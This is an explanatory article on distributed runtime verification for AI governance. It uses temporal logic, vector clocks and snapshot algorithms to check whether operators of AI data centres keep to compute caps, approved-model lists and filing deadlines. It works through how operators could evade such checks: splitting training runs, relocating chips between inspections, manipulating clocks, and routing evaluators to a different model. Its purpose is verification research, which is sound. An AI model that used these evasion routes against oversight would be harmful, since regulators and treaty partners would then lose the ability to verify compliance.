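# Distributed runtime verification for AI governance: checking that running AI workloads respect declared constraints

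## What is to be verified, and by whom

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs by comparing what the system does with a rule fixed in advance. Distributed runtime verification does the same for a system whose parts run on many machines, often at several sites and under more than one owner. In AI governance, it would let others check whether an operator is keeping its AI work within a promised limit, such as a ceiling on the computation used to train a model, without relying on the operator's word.

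### The machines, and an invented operator

A chatbot runs on a good deal of equipment. The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A server houses several accelerators together with ordinary processors. Fast links join servers into a cluster, and a data centre hosts one or more clusters. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and an accelerator's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

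A workload is any program running on accelerators. Training is the workload that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count AI development as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, and it too can involve many machines. A frontier model typically needs several GPUs at once (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*), and a single request may pass through several servers that handle login, scheduling and document retrieval as well as the model itself. A popular service runs many copies of this arrangement, so no single machine holds a record of everything the service did.

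An invented operator will make the rest concrete. It owns 10,000 accelerators of 10^15 FLOP/s each, half at one site and half at another, and it has declared four rules:

- **the compute cap**: no training run exceeds 10^24 FLOP;
- **the approved-model rule**: only models on an agreed list serve requests;
- **the filing rule**: no model goes into service before the operator has filed its evaluation, the results of tests for dangerous abilities;
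- **the use ban**: nobody uses a model for a named harmful purpose.

At peak speed, the two sites together perform 10^19 FLOP per second and reach the cap in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. One site alone would need about 56 hours. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40% of peak the two sites would need just under three days.

The hardware figures and the threshold come from a rough calculation by Gloria Z, who took 10^24 FLOP from a treaty text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to estimate how much an operator could hide. If 1% of the accelerators work in secret, those 100 chips reach the threshold in about 116 days (Gloria Z rounds this to 100). The threshold is about 0.3% of what all the operator's accelerators can compute in a year at full rate, so a verifier who accounts for 99% of that computation could still miss three forbidden runs.

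### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that operates the hardware and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security, and allow that the prover may be trying to prove something false. How hard the prover will try to deceive the verifier, and by what means, depends a great deal on who the two parties are.

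A customer may rent a cloud provider's machines, which it will never see, perhaps to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on new data). Gloria Z describes the adversary in this case as a provider that wants to cut corners for commercial reasons, and the proposed checks are proportionate to that threat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system in which the provider records fingerprints of intermediate results during fine-tuning, and a protected part of the processor can later recompute small blocks of the work for comparison. The customer can also be the one whose work is checked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cloud customers who prove facts about their own workloads to the provider or to a regulator.

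A regulator has the legal power to demand a company's documents or send auditors, but it can see the machines only through the company. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, reports that the EU, the United States and China have all adopted laws or initiatives that combine audits with self-reporting. It also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

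Rival states are the hardest case. A state that wants to cheat controls the building, can open the machines, and may have influence over the firms that made the chips. The verifier is also under suspicion, because an inspector who can read a model's weights can steal them. Baker and colleagues therefore look for methods that reveal whether a rule is being followed and as little else as possible. Their concern is that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Plan A, for example, is a proposed deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and somebody would have to be able to prove that the centres run the code they claim to run.

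Nuclear arms control offers two models for who does the checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. A government could also be both a verifier of companies at home and a prover to other states.

### Checking while the system runs

The runtime verification research community grew up around ordinary software. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes the field's two main activities as building a monitor from a specification and using it to analyse what the system does. In *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018), the system sends events to the monitor, and the sequence of events is called the trace. The monitor reads the trace and returns one of three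 verdicts: the run complies, the run violates the specification, or no final verdict is possible yet. For the approved-model rule, an event might record that a certain server answered a request with a certain model, and one event naming an unlisted model would be enough for a verdict of violation.

Runtime verification differs from testing a model before release. Such tests measure what the model can do, but their results don't show which model the servers load a month later. The filing rule depends on them having happened, but checking the rule means determining whether the filing or the first day of service came first.

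Runtime verification checks only the executions that actually happen, and usually only the beginning of them. It gives up the generality of methods such as model checking, which prove a program correct in advance by exploring every state it could reach. Sánchez and colleagues point out that large systems have too many states to explore this way. Governance also requires checking the run itself because a proof about one program gives no assurance if the prover secretly runs another.

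Runtime verification can resemble reading logs after an accident, since both may examine records after the run. But an accident investigator starts from a harm and works backwards through whatever records survive, whereas in runtime verification somebody has chosen the rule and arranged for the evidence before the run begins. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on a data centre's cables that fingerprint all traffic as it passes, so that an auditor can later pick out records and demand the data behind them. This counts as runtime verification because the prover can no longer change the evidence by the time the auditor asks for it.

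Sánchez and colleagues describe many problems that arise when the monitored system is spread over many machines. Clocks drift apart, so it may be impossible to establish the order of events on two machines. Parts fail independently. Owners withhold or blur data for confidentiality, which limits the rules that anyone can monitor. El-Hokayem and Falcone simplify the problem by assuming that no monitor is malicious, every message eventually arrives, and all components share a common clock. These assumptions are sensible when the builder of a system wants to find its own faults. In AI governance the first one fails, because the prover owns the machines that produce the events and may have strong reasons to forge them.

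The two research communities have had limited contact, as far as their own accounts show. Baker and colleagues list machine learning, AI policy, computer security and cryptography, international relations and arms control as the areas they reviewed, but not runtime verification. *Proof of Execution* (2026) does draw on the runtime-verification literature, but it covers the authorisation of actions by individual AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), not the computation inside data centres. The meaning of "runtime verification" has also shifted. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), it means checking an agent's output against yes/no questions in plain English, such as whether a reply cites the regulation it applies.

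### Accuracy, adherence and completeness

Most AI verification schemes begin with a declaration, in which the prover reports what its accelerators did. The verifier then tries to determine whether the report is reliable. Gloria Z divides this task into accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness. Baker and colleagues use a framework from nuclear inspection to reach nearly the same division, and call the parts subgoals.

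Accuracy (their subgoal 1A) means that the declared work happened as declared. The hypothetical operator might report a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP that actually took twice as much. It might also overstate the computation an innocent workload needs and use the difference for something it does not declare.

Adherence (subgoal 1B) means that the declared work, if the declaration is true, complies with the rule. An honest declaration can still describe a breach. Baker and colleagues give the example of a prover who openly declares a deployment and hopes that nobody notices the missing approval. An operator could break the filing rule in the same way.

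Completeness means that no work happened beyond what the prover declared. Subgoal 2A is to rule out undeclared work on machines the verifier knows about, and subgoal 2B is to rule it out on machines it doesn't. If 100 of the operator's accelerators are training a model while the declaration lists them as idle, 2A fails. If the operator is running workloads at a third site, in a disused warehouse the verifier doesn't know about, 2B fails.

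Baker and colleagues argue that if all of these hold, it follows logically that the prover has made no large-scale use of computation against the rules. A rational cheat would therefore break the rules under the subgoal with the weakest check, so the whole regime is only about as strong as that check. It may be slightly weaker, because a cheat could split the violation. For example, the operator could perform half of a 10^24 FLOP run on supposedly idle chips and the other half in the warehouse, and checks that look for a full 10^24 FLOP in either place would find nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold that each check must detect.

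Verifying one part does not verify the others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden work an electricity meter could expose, but has to assume that the declared work really ran, since a meter alone cannot confirm that. Cankaya and colleagues designed their cable devices for subgoals 1A and 2A, and treat hidden machines as out of scope. None of the subgoals covers whether the rules themselves are effective, such as whether a cap of 10^24 FLOP prevents any harm. Baker and colleagues regard writing good technical rules as a separate unsolved problem.

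### What exists today

Some of this verification is already in commercial use. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a company called Tinfoil offer private inference, in which the user's device sends data only after the server's hardware has signed a report of the software loaded on it (attestation). The report is useful evidence about one running copy of a service, but it does not cover the whole machine. Gloria Z observes that the operator could start a second, isolated copy on the same hardware with a different model and no monitoring. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, which describes it as a way to verify the identity and location of chips. This helps against smuggling and hidden clusters but does not show what the chips compute.

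Experiments on verifying what chips compute have gone further, but at a very small scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A detector fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The model had only 168 million parameters, and nobody tuned the disguises to evade the detector. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for each of the invented operator's 10,000 accelerators, the verifier would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

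Most work on the larger task is still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside the chip to whistleblower programmes, and judge that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Cankaya and colleagues specify their cable device in detail but have not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Inference has had less attention than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing instruments for governing computation were designed with training in mind. Three of the invented operator's four rules, however, concern models already in service.

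Nobody appears to run a system that verifies accuracy, adherence and completeness together, even at one data centre. Experts disagree widely about how far off such a system is. For hardware-based verification between states, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would let the data centres start up again.

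## Turning a rule into something a monitor can decide

A monitor reads a trace of events, so before it can check a sentence from a law or a treaty, someone has to choose which events go into the trace, name the facts that are true or false at each step, and state which sequences of those facts comply with the sentence. The logic for doing this is about fifty years old and works well, and most of the difficulty comes from the words in the rule.

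### The rules as formulas

Researchers in runtime verification often use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about an infinite trace. It adds a few operators to the ordinary ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then):

- **G p** ("always p"): p is true at this step and at every later step.
- **F p** ("eventually p"): p is true at this step or at some later step.
- **p U q** ("p until q"): q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that.

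With these, three of the invented operator's four rules become formulas:

- **The compute cap:** G (flop(r) ≤ 10^24), for every training run r. At every step, the total computation that run r has used so far is at most 10^24 FLOP.
- **The approved-model rule:** G (serve(m) → listed(m)), for every model m. Whenever model m answers a request, m is on the agreed list at that moment.
- **The filing rule:** (¬serve(m) U filed(m)) ∨ G ¬serve(m), for every model m. Either m answers no requests until the operator has filed its evaluation, or m never answers a request at all.

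LTL cannot do addition, so a counter outside the logic has to keep the running total flop(r) and supply a true or false value at each step. The filing rule needs its second half because U requires the filing to happen eventually. Without that half, an operator that trained a model and then shelved it would be in breach for not filing an unnecessary evaluation.

The filing rule also has a small loophole. The formula does not restrict what happens in the step when the filing is made, so if the trace has one step per day, an operator could start serving a model in the morning, file in the afternoon and still comply. The drafter can close the loophole by using shorter steps, provided that the clocks at the data centre and the filing office are synchronised closely enough to show which event came first.

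### Three verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has observed only a finite beginning. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* therefore defines three verdicts: true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if none does, and undecided otherwise.

The monitor for the filing rule has three states and starts in "undecided". If the filing arrives, the monitor moves to "true" and stays there, because nothing that happens later can undo the filing. If the model answers a request before the filing arrives, the monitor moves to "false" and stays there. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to give the same verdict to an operator that had filed and one that had done nothing yet, although the second could still break the rule.

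Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that builds such a machine from any LTL formula. It translates both the formula and its negation into automata and runs the two side by side on the trace. If the automaton for the formula reaches a point from which no acceptable continuation exists, the verdict is false. If this happens to the automaton for the negation, the verdict is true. The monitor always reports a verdict at the earliest step where the trace so far determines it. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but when they built monitors for 54 formulas from a published collection of common software specifications, the number of states was roughly in line with the length of the formula. Computing a verdict is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty in AI verification, and it is much harder to get events that the prover has not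 forged.

### What a finite trace can settle

A finite trace is enough to show that a workload has broken the compute cap, because once the counter passes 10^24, no later event can bring it back down. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call such rules safety properties, which informally means that some "bad thing" never happens. In their definition, P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates P has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates P for every continuation β. The approved-model rule and the filing rule are safety properties too.

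Suppose the operator had promised instead that it "will eventually evaluate" model m, or F eval(m). A year without an evaluation does not refute this, because the evaluation could still happen the next day. This is a liveness property, which requires some "good thing" to happen at some point. Formally, every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ satisfies P. A regulator can confirm that the operator has kept such a promise but can never show that the operator has broken it.

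A promise about every model is even harder to monitor. No finite record can confirm or refute "Whenever the operator deploys a model, it will eventually evaluate it", or G (deploy → F eval), because the operator could always deploy another model and never evaluate it, and any missing evaluations could still arrive. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can produce a verdict of true or false. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Of the 97 usable formulas in the collection they tested, 43 could never produce a definite verdict, so careful engineers evidently write unmonitorable rules quite often, and there is no reason to expect legislators to do better.

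Adding a deadline lets a monitor detect when the promise is broken. "Whenever the operator deploys a model, it evaluates it within 30 days" is a safety property, because once a trace contains a deployment followed by 30 days without an evaluation, no later event can undo the violation. Checking this requires the trace to record time, for example with a daily clock event. Phrases such as "in due course" or "as soon as practicable" have the same defect as "eventually" until someone gives them a specific time limit.

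Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which helps anyone drafting a rule see which part needs a deadline. In the rule "the operator shall keep m out of service until it has filed, and shall file", a monitor can detect a violation of the first part, which is a safety property. It can detect a violation of the second, a liveness property, only if the rule sets a date for filing.

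But monitorability guarantees only that a definite verdict always remains possible, and an honest operator may never receive one. The verdict on the compute cap stays "undecided" for as long as the run might continue. El-Hokayem and Falcone mention finer sets of verdicts that include "currently true" and "currently false", which would at least distinguish an operator well under its cap from one with an overdue task. Another remedy is to let the operator formally close a run, so that the cap has to hold only until closure and the monitor can then return "true". But closure would achieve little if the operator could keep training the finished weights as a new run.

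If a monitor for a safety property never reports "false", however long the trace, no violation has occurred. Bauer and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for some monitorable rules that are not safety properties, because the monitor can return "undecided" forever both on a trace that complies and on one that does not.

### Reporting a breach and preventing one

A monitor that does more than watch can stop a program just before a forbidden step. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider examines which rules such a monitor can enforce. It judges each run on its own, without access to future steps, and must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that under these conditions it can enforce only safety properties.

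Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program stops the count, and the monitor can enforce the rule.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues turn this into a general test. They divide events into those the monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. In one of their examples, nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure but can refuse the login, so it can enforce the rule. In another, every request must receive a delivery within three time units. The violation occurs at a clock tick, which the monitor can't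 block, so it can only record the violation.

The filing rule is enforceable on this test because the forbidden event is an answer to a request, which a suitably placed monitor could block. The 30-day evaluation rule is not enforceable, because the forbidden event is the end of the thirtieth day, which a monitor cannot block. A drafter who wants prevention can reword it as "after 30 days, an unevaluated model answers no requests", which a monitor could enforce by blocking answers. The compute cap is a limit on steps rather than seconds, so a device that could halt the accelerators could enforce it.

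Both analyses assume that the monitor controls the system. Schneider lists the conditions: the monitor can stop the target, it receives every relevant event, and the target cannot tamper with it. A company that monitors its own software can meet these conditions, but a regulator or a rival state usually cannot, because the prover owns the machines. The realistic aim is then often to report a breach in time for somebody to act on it.

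At peak speed, the invented operator reaches the compute cap in just under 28 hours. A run could begin just after a report, so the interval between reports, plus the time the verifier needs to read one and have the machines stopped, must total less than 28 hours. Daily reports leave less than four hours to react. With weekly reports, the operator could reach six times the cap before the verifier saw anything. Hourly reports with an hour to react are workable, but the operator can perform 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP in those two hours, so the alarm has to be set to go off at about 93% of the cap.

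Daily reports would leave more margin if the accelerators ran at 40% of peak speed. But an operator with 100,000 of the same accelerators would reach the cap in under three hours at peak. At around that size, reporting can no longer prevent an operator from exceeding the cap, and the alternative is to have accelerators halt unless they receive permission for the next portion of work.

A late report can still support a penalty or an order to keep the model out of service, and the prospect of either may deter the operator. It cannot undo the training, since the weights exist by then and the operator can copy them. Delay matters less for the approved-model rule, because the harm from an unlisted model presumably grows with the number of requests it answers, so a report after an hour prevents most of it.

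### Rules that compare several runs

All the rules above are trace properties, meaning that one can judge each trace on its own. Some important rules require judging a whole collection of traces together. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for such a rule, which they define formally as a set of trace properties. Their examples include secure information flow and service-level agreements. Schneider explains that information flow is a hyperproperty because whether an observer can learn a secret from one run depends on what the observer would have seen in other runs with a different secret.

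Verification raises this problem because the prover will want assurance that an inspection reveals nothing about its model weights. No single inspection record can establish that, because the claim is that the inspector would have seen the same things if the weights had been different, as long as the facts under inspection were the same.

As a second example, an operator might promise that its service treats an official evaluator like any other user. A record of the evaluator's questions and the model's answers could look normal even if the operator had routed the evaluator to a more cautious model. The verifier also needs the answers an ordinary user would get to the same questions, which it can obtain by asking through an ordinary account. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so only a difference too large to be explained by chance would refute the promise. Matching answers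 would not prove it, however many there were, because the operator may treat the next question differently.

According to Schneider, monitors said to prevent leaks generally enforce a stricter trace property instead. For example, a stricter rule might allow an inspection device to send only the message "compliant" or "not compliant". A monitor can enforce that rule, which limits the leak to what the verdict itself reveals. But the device then also has to withhold harmless details that would help the verifier understand a failure.

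A rule that covers several training runs can be an ordinary safety property rather than a hyperproperty. For example, "all training runs this year total less than 10^25 FLOP" is a safety property with a larger counter if the trace covers everything the operator does. The hard part for the verifier is obtaining such a trace.

### Terms with no agreed measure

The formula for the compute cap uses r for a training run, but there is no agreed way to tell where one run ends and another begins. The operator could train a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, save the weights, and start a new job from them with another 6 × 10^23. Each job is well under the cap, but training the resulting model has taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

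The obvious repair is to count computation by model, so that each model's total includes the total of whatever weights it started from. This handles the split run, but the monitor must know the starting weights of every job, and harder cases remain. A model may learn from text that another model generated, and it is unclear how much of the other model's computation should count. Two groups of machines may also train separately and combine their results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several facilities with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, and the invented operator has two sites of that size.

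"The same model" is no easier to define. The approved list could identify each model by a cryptographic hash of its weights, which is exact and easy to check. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so an operator that compresses an approved model to run it more cheaply would be serving an unlisted one. If the list instead allows "minor modifications", someone has to judge what counts as minor, and a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its behaviour unchanged. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions and tools that the operator supplies alongside the weights, which may matter as much to what the service can do. For evaluations, Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights under test are the same as those in deployment. This standard is clear, but it would require a new evaluation after each update.

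The approved-model rule also depends on how "serve" is defined. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file, and points out that the formula captures the rule only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The operator's model might answer the public through a website, run overnight batches for a business customer, or write code for the operator's own staff. If serve(m) includes only the website, the rule covers only part of what the model does.

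Defining these terms involves a trade-off between precision and coverage. A monitor can decide whether a narrow definition is met, but an operator can also find ways to avoid meeting it. A broad definition catches more but leaves borderline cases to human judgement, and in a treaty both sides would have to trust whoever makes those judgements.

The use ban has a more basic problem, which is that no machine emits an event called "harmful", even though G ¬harmful(m) is a well-formed formula and a safety property. A request to explain how a pathogen spreads could come from a nurse or from somebody planning an attack, and the trace would be the same. The verifier can replace purpose with something observable, such as a warning from an automated classifier or a request from a banned customer. The monitor then decides whether that event occurred, and how well the event corresponds to the purpose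 behind the request is a separate empirical question.

### Constraints in laws, proposals and promises

Real constraints differ from the invented operator's rules mainly in what happens at the threshold. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a notice at its threshold rather than setting a ceiling on computation. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Written as a formula, this is a deadline rule in which a notice must follow within 14 days whenever flop(m) passes 10^25. A monitor would have to observe the model's cumulative computation and the date of the notice, and it could report a missed deadline but not prevent it.

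The two weeks run from when the model meets the threshold or when the provider knows that it will, whichever comes first. A monitor that observes only hardware cannot detect what the provider knows. The invented operator would need 11.6 days at peak speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, so such a monitor might start the two-week count more than a week late. The provider can also contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold. A verdict on the FLOP count therefore settles only whether the presumption applies.

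California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so developers can't avoid the count by using integer arithmetic, and it includes later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. This duty follows the form of the filing rule, with same-step filing expressly allowed, and a monitor would need only the dates of publication and first service to check it. The duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, which again raises the question of when two models are the same. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but only the developer can date the discovery.

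Proposed treaties come closest to the compute cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which is the source of the 10^24 figure, would forbid larger runs. To verify limits of this kind, Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and the verifier checks it. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. This requires the monitor to follow every chip rather than every run. Since a forbidden run needs only about 0.3% of the invented operator's yearly capacity, the register would have to be almost complete. Scher and Thiergart consider such verification difficult, and most of the methods they survey still need years of research.

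Voluntary undertakings are usually the hardest to monitor. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds that the company would set itself. The company also judges whether a risk exceeds its threshold, so an outside monitor could check little more than whether the company had published its thresholds before deploying the model. The company can also revise its undertaking, so a monitor would have to know which version applied on each day.

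In an early proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) assigned much of the work of collecting events to the cloud providers that rent out accelerators. The providers would record how much computation each customer used, verify customers' identities and some facts about their workloads, and in some cases refuse service to those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues compared this with the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, under which the US government had begun to require reports on foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

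The legal setting no longer exists, but Heim and colleagues' analysis of what a provider can see is still useful. They argued that billing records and basic technical data would probably be enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate the computation used. Both are needed to check the compute cap, although they left open how to stop customers from disguising their workloads. Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider could not tell what data the customer had trained on or whether it had run a particular evaluation. The proposal also works less well where the AI company owns the data centres or has an exclusive partnership with the firm that does, because the record keeper then has a stake in what the records show. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to computation that a company supplies to itself.

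## Properties that no single machine can see

A formula such as G (flop(r) ≤ 10^24) refers to a single trace that contains every relevant event in order, but in practice nobody has one. The hypothetical operator has 10,000 accelerators at two sites, each machine records only its own events, and the filing office keeps separate records elsewhere.

Only some rules require information from more than one machine to check. A single server can break the approved-model rule, and a monitor on that server can detect the breach without data from other machines. Checking the compute cap requires adding up the compute used by all the machines that worked on a run. Checking the filing rule requires knowing the order of two events that happen in different buildings.

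### Order without a shared clock

Clocks on different machines drift apart, so *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines an order of events that doesn't need clocks. Event a "happened before" event b, written a → b, if both occur on the same machine and a comes first, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from a to b. This means that a could have influenced b. If neither a → b nor b → a, the events are concurrent.

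Suppose the filing office sends a receipt when it accepts an evaluation, and the operator's server starts answering requests only after the receipt arrives. The receipt links the filing to the first answer, so the filing certainly came first, even if every clock is wrong. If no message connects the two events, they are concurrent, and the happened-before relation does not order them.

Going by the order in which reports arrive does not solve the problem. Lamport shows that a central process which handles requests in order of arrival can get their true order wrong. For example, the operator might send its filing to the verifier and then tell the second site to begin service. If the site's report of its first answer travels over a faster connection, it arrives before the filing, and the verifier records a breach that never happened. (The drafter also has to decide whether a filing counts from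 when the operator sends it or from when the office receives it.)

Lamport's logical clocks give each event a number consistent with this order. Each machine keeps a counter, increases it between events, and includes its value in every message. A machine that receives a message moves its own counter past the value in the message. If a → b, then a has the smaller number, but a smaller number does not prove that a → b, because the events may be concurrent.

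Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. *Monitoring Distributed Component-Based Systems* (Nazarpour, Falcone and colleagues, 2017) uses them to order events. Each machine keeps a list of counters, one for every machine, with the latest value it has received from each. If the filing office's counter is listed first and the server's second, the filing gets (1, 0), sending the receipt gets (2, 0), its arrival gets (2, 1) and the server's first answer gets (2, 2). No entry in (1, 0) exceeds the matching entry in (2, 2), and at least one is smaller, so the filing came first. If the server starts without waiting for a receipt, its first answer gets (0, 1). The first entry is larger in (1, 0) and the second is larger in (0, 1), so the filing and the answer are concurrent.

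A dishonest operator can write any numbers into its own lists. The office could make this harder by putting an unpredictable code in the receipt and requiring the server to include that code in the record of the first answer. The operator could not have written that record before filing, but it could still have served the model earlier without recording it.

### What one second changes

Suppose the verifier relies on ordinary clocks that disagree by one second. The operator's accelerators perform at most 10^19 FLOP in that second, so the total for a run at any given time is wrong by at most 0.001% of the cap, which is negligible for a running sum. If the clocks disagreed by an hour, the total would be wrong by at most 3.6% of the cap.

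The filing rule is much more sensitive to clock error. Suppose the office stamps the filing at 12:00:00.4, and the server, whose clock is one second fast, stamps its first answer at 12:00:00.9. The timestamps show the filing half a second before the answer, but the server really answered at 11:59:59.9, so the operator broke the rule.

If the verifier knows that no two clocks differ by more than some amount ε, timestamps more than ε apart show which event came first. For timestamps closer than that, a monitor has to consider both orders. *Distributed Runtime Verification Under Partial Synchrony* (Ganguly, Momtaz and Bonakdarpour, 2020) takes this approach, using a constraint solver to evaluate an LTL formula under a known bound on clock disagreement. A drafter can also avoid ambiguous cases by requiring the first answer's timestamp to be at least a minute later than the filing's. The order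 is then certain as long as the clocks agree to within a minute, and the delay hardly affects the operator. This requires a clock that the prover does not control, because an operator that sets its own server's clock can shift it by much more than a minute.

### Counting things that move

A running total of computation never falls, so a verifier that reads the accelerators' counters at different moments may underestimate the sum but never overestimate it. An alarm that the sum has exceeded a limit is therefore always correct, although it may be late. Quantities that move between machines are harder to count because the verifier can include them twice or miss them.

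Chandy and Lamport illustrate this in *Distributed Snapshots* with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the sender while it still holds the token, and the connection after the token has left, the record shows two tokens. If the observer records the connection before the token is sent, and the sender afterwards, the record shows none.

An inspection of chips can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 accelerators but has secretly moved 100 to a warehouse, leaving 5,000 at one site and 4,900 at another. Inspectors count 5,000 at the first site. Overnight the operator moves 100 of those to the second site, where inspectors count 5,000 the next morning. The counts add up to the declared 10,000, although the two sites hold only 9,900. Recording serial numbers would expose this trick, but a training job or a copy of a model's weights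 has no serial number unless someone assigns one.

Chandy and Lamport's solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. Any process can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before it sends anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records that connection as empty, and sends out markers of its own.
3. When a process that has already recorded its state receives a marker, it records the messages that arrived on that connection after it recorded its state and before the marker came.

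The method relies on each connection delivering messages in the order they were sent. In the chip example, inspectors at the first site would finish counting and then send a sealed note to the second site before any more lorries left. Inspectors at the second site would count when the note arrived. If they had already counted, they would add any chips that had arrived between their count and the note. With notes going in both directions, the inspectors would count every chip exactly once.

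The resulting snapshot may describe a state that never existed at any one instant, but that the system could have passed through during the recording. Such a snapshot can detect what Chandy and Lamport call stable properties, which remain true once they become true. "This run has used more than 10^24 FLOP" is stable, so it will still be true after a snapshot shows it. "Both sites are training at this moment" is not stable, and hourly snapshots could miss it every time. The method also needs to cover every connection, because a prover can still move chips along a road that the inspectors don't know about.

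### Conditions that possibly held

To check a condition that can switch between true and false, a monitor has to consider every order of events that the records allow. Nazarpour and colleagues use a central observer, which receives partly ordered events and builds a grid of possible global states (a computation lattice). Each path through the grid is one such order.

Suppose site A starts and stops one training job, site B does the same, and the sites exchange no messages. Since each job starts before it stops, the four events can occur in six possible orders. The jobs overlap in four of these, and in the other two, one job finishes before the other starts. The sites' records can't show which of the six orders happened.

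Cooper and Marzullo introduced two terms for this situation in 1991. A condition *possibly* held if it was true at some point in at least one history that fits the records, and it *definitely* held if it was true at some point in every such history. In the example, the sites possibly trained at the same time, but not definitely. If each site sends the other a message after starting its job, and each message arrives before the receiving site stops, then both starts must come before both stops, so the jobs definitely overlap.

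A possible breach might justify an inspection or a request for more records, while a penalty would require a definite breach. When clocks are badly synchronised, checking the filing rule often shows only a possible breach, so an operator that wanted to avoid a definite finding would have a reason to leave its clocks that way and send few messages. The rule could address this by requiring the operator to prove the order of events.

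The grid can become enormous. If n machines each change state once and exchange no messages, there are 2^n possible global states. Checking whether any of them satisfies an arbitrary logical condition is the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient solution. Chase and Garg published a proof in 1998 that detecting global conditions is NP-complete in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Nazarpour and colleagues keep their grid small by removing states that the monitor no longer needs, and in their experiments its size did not depend on the number of events received. This helps with long records, but the worst case is still exponential.

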